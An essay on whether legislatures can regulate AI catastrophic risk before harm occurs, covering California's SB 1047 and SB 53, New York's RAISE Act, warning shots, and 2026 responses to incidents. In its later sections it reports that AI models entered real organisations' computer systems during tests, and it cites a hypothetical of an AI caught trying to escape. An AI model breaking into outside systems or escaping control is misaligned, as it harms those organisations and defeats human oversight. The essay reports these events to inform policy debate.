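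Congress took thirteen years to pass the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, although only one House member and no senators voted against the final bill. The delay did little damage because cheap genetic testing arrived at about the same time as the law. The act doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, which is a large gap.

Rules on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, came much faster. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments because they feared creating new germs. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, the following February to work out safety levels. In June 1976, when no one was known to have fallen ill, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that set stricter laboratory precautions for riskier experiments.

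The NIH's 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA research are probably the best example of a government acting before any harm, but they were not legislation. Scientists in the field raised the alarm themselves, few laboratories did the research, and the NIH funded most of it, so the agency could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants. Private companies were exempt. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to everyone but passed none.

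As in the DNA case, many of the warnings about AI have come from the people who build it. But the largest AI models, unlike the DNA research, are funded by private investors, so no public agency can withhold the money.

### Three bills on catastrophic risk

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first serious attempt in an American state to legislate against an AI catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm, and to be able to turn their models off.

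The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action campaigned for the bill. They had no victim to present, so the bill's supporters relied on other ways to make their case. The text described possible disasters, such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, wrote letters of support. Wiener also argued that the bill mostly held companies to promises they had already made, such as the safety commitments sixteen of them signed in Seoul in May 2024.

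More than 125 Hollywood figures, including Jane Fonda and J. J. Abrams, signed an open letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. They were only spokespersons, since none of them had suffered the harms the bill described. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress from California opposed the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, although he wrote in the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He objected that the bill singled out the largest models without an analysis of how AI was developing to support this choice. According to Michigan Public (2024), he also wrote that "smaller, specialized models" might prove as dangerous. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the bill only required companies to have a safety policy, publish it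 and follow it.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report, which they published in June 2025. They argued that evidence need not come from observed harm, since people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. Wiener based Senate Bill 53 on their recommendations. An analysis by the California State Assembly called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto, and the California Governor's Office (2025) credited the experts' report.

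| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and outcome | California, vetoed September 2024 | California, law since September 2025 | New York, signed December 2025 | New York, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties | Safety plan, outside audits, ability to shut a model down | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours, no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
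| Penalties | Liability for harm, with fines tied to training costs | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

Senate Bill 53 dropped the shutdown duty, the audits and the liability for harm. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Some of the largest technology companies still spent millions opposing it at the last minute, according to Government Technology, but Anthropic endorsed it. No AI disaster took place between the veto and the signature, so the cuts and the expert report explain the two bills' different outcomes better than a victim does.

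In June 2025 the New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. That November a political fund backed by AI investors announced that it would oppose Bores's campaign for Congress.

In December Governor Kathy Hochul replaced the text of New York's AI safety bill with wording almost identical to California's, according to sources quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that she threatened to veto the bill without these changes. She wrote in a memorandum that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

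Legislative leaders won some of it back, according to City & State (2025). The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the 72-hour deadline and a new developer-funded office that can issue rules. The amended act of March 2026 also defines large companies by revenue instead of computing power (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

Legislators in two big states passed laws against harms that had not yet happened. Both governors insisted on weaker versions, and neither had to face a bereaved parent. But California's chatbot bill was also weakened, even though one such parent, Megan Garcia, was in Sacramento to support it, so a victim might not have saved the stronger texts. A victim would more likely have made the bills politically harder to veto.

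### Warning shots

Even if legislatures respond best to a shock, they could still act in time, because a small disaster could come before a large one. AI safety researchers call the smaller disaster a warning shot. In a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, described a warning shot as an event that makes many of the people who matter, such as governments and researchers, substantially more worried about AI risks and more supportive of work to reduce them.

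Some researchers have found this reassuring. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, told the research group AI Impacts in 2019 that AI would probably improve gradually enough for developers to see problems in weaker systems and fix them. Many legislators also count on problems appearing in time to act, though not happily. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat in the US Senate, according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

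One good precedent is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted but nobody died at the site. Within a year, the American nuclear industry had set up its own safety body, and federal regulators had tightened operator training and emergency planning. These reforms did not protect everybody, and a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986.

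Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would make it socially safe to panic about AI. He relied on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. 75% of people sitting alone reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. A fire alarm works because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. Yudkowsky expected experts to keep disagreeing about AI until very late.

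Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, made a different objection in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet governments did not even agree to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, so a warning shot may produce alarm without the right policy. The comparison is a bit unfair, because scientists still dispute whether research played any part in Covid-19, but the pandemic did lead to much less preparation for the next one than many experts had hoped.

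In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubted that catching an AI system trying to escape would persuade its developer to stop using it. He reasoned that others at the company could say the system was only imitating stories about AI, that outsiders would find the evidence hard to judge, and that the company would still have competitors.

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed a way to trigger safeguards without waiting for someone to get hurt. Companies or governments commit in advance to having particular safeguards in place if tests show that a model can do a particular dangerous thing. This only works if they keep the commitment when the result is inconvenient.

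### The test of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during tests. The events fit Kokotajlo's description fairly well, because they were real, the companies admitted them, and the immediate damage was limited. The victims were organisations, and no individual became widely known as a victim.

The first official response was a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, which the White House finalised by 4 August, weeks after the first disclosures (Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Officials had presumably started work on it earlier, so the incidents at most sped it up.

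By 10 September senators from both parties were also preparing a safety bill and might introduce it within a week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were discussing whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. On 12 September the heads of several AI companies publicly asked for more government oversight, and two days later President Trump called the efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy". The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

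What the White House produced instead, on 29 September, was the Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the term Trump prefers for AI. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- the company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour;
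- a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works;
- an outside auditor checks it again;
- an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Under one clause of the accord, companies should ensure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. This clause matches the incidents so closely that they very likely prompted it. Basu also presents the accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. The rest of the accord is less original. In July 2023, President Biden had obtained voluntary promises of internal and outside testing from seven companies, with no incident to prompt them. The incidents probably determined the date of the accord and the clause on hacking, and gave the companies a reason to attend.

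The accord is not law, but Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to create the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month.

On the day of the signing, Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created a safety board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they threatened national security. Ted Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board too much power and that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in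 a closed manner".

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said the Senate should return to Washington if a "catastrophic event" occurred before the election. So even a supporter of immediate action did not think that what had already happened would force Congress to act. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

Events in Europe took a different course because the European Union had already adopted its AI Act in 2024. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, just after the first disclosures. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first test of those rules. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that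 the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The incidents clearly triggered these inquiries, since the Commission asked about the breaches themselves and whether they had reached organisations in the EU. The Commission already had the power to ask, so it did not need an individual victim. American officials had no comparable federal power when they faced the same events, and they obtained promises instead.

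### When early laws misfire

The EU's inquiry also shows a problem with legislating early. The AI Act exempts research, and the drafters of that exemption seem not to have expected a test to hurt outsiders. Because the incidents happened during testing, some lawyers doubt that the act covers them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission could still argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal work.

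California's Senate Bill 53 may have a similar gap. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that enters another company's computers without injuring anyone may fall outside that part of the definition. The drafters had a catastrophe in mind, but a less serious incident happened first.

Senate Bill 1047 could also have missed some very capable models, because its threshold was a training cost of $100 million. Four months after Newsom vetoed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a very capable model whose main training run, by the company's own estimate, cost under $6 million. Newsom had worried about smaller models and warned that a law aimed only at large ones could create a "false sense of security." In hindsight, his concern looks better founded than many of the bill's supporters allowed at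 the time.

Laws passed before a harm occurs can also restrict speech. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon because it feared how criminals and hostile states might use it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer code is speech, and the government relaxed most of the controls in 2000. Online shopping now depends on the kind of software those rules restricted. The same free-speech objection could apply to a ban on publishing AI models and to California's blocked law on election deepfakes, which legislators wrote mostly about fakes they expected to see.

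Courts are less likely to block laws that only require disclosure, but they still can. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped California from forcing social media companies to report how they define hate speech and disinformation. Senate Bill 53 should be easier to defend, because a company's description of its own safety tests is closer to ordinary product information.

These are examples of bad drafting, which can also happen when legislators pass a law in a panic after a disaster, so they don't show that waiting is better. A stronger argument against early action is that a mistaken law is hard to remove, but that depends on how it can be changed. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed Berg's letter in 1974 and later thought the alarm had been a mistake. But the NIH could loosen its guidelines without asking Congress, and it did so from 1978, as experiments turned out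 to be less dangerous than scientists had feared. New York's new office will be able to revise its rules in a similar way, whereas in California a state department can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature has to pass.
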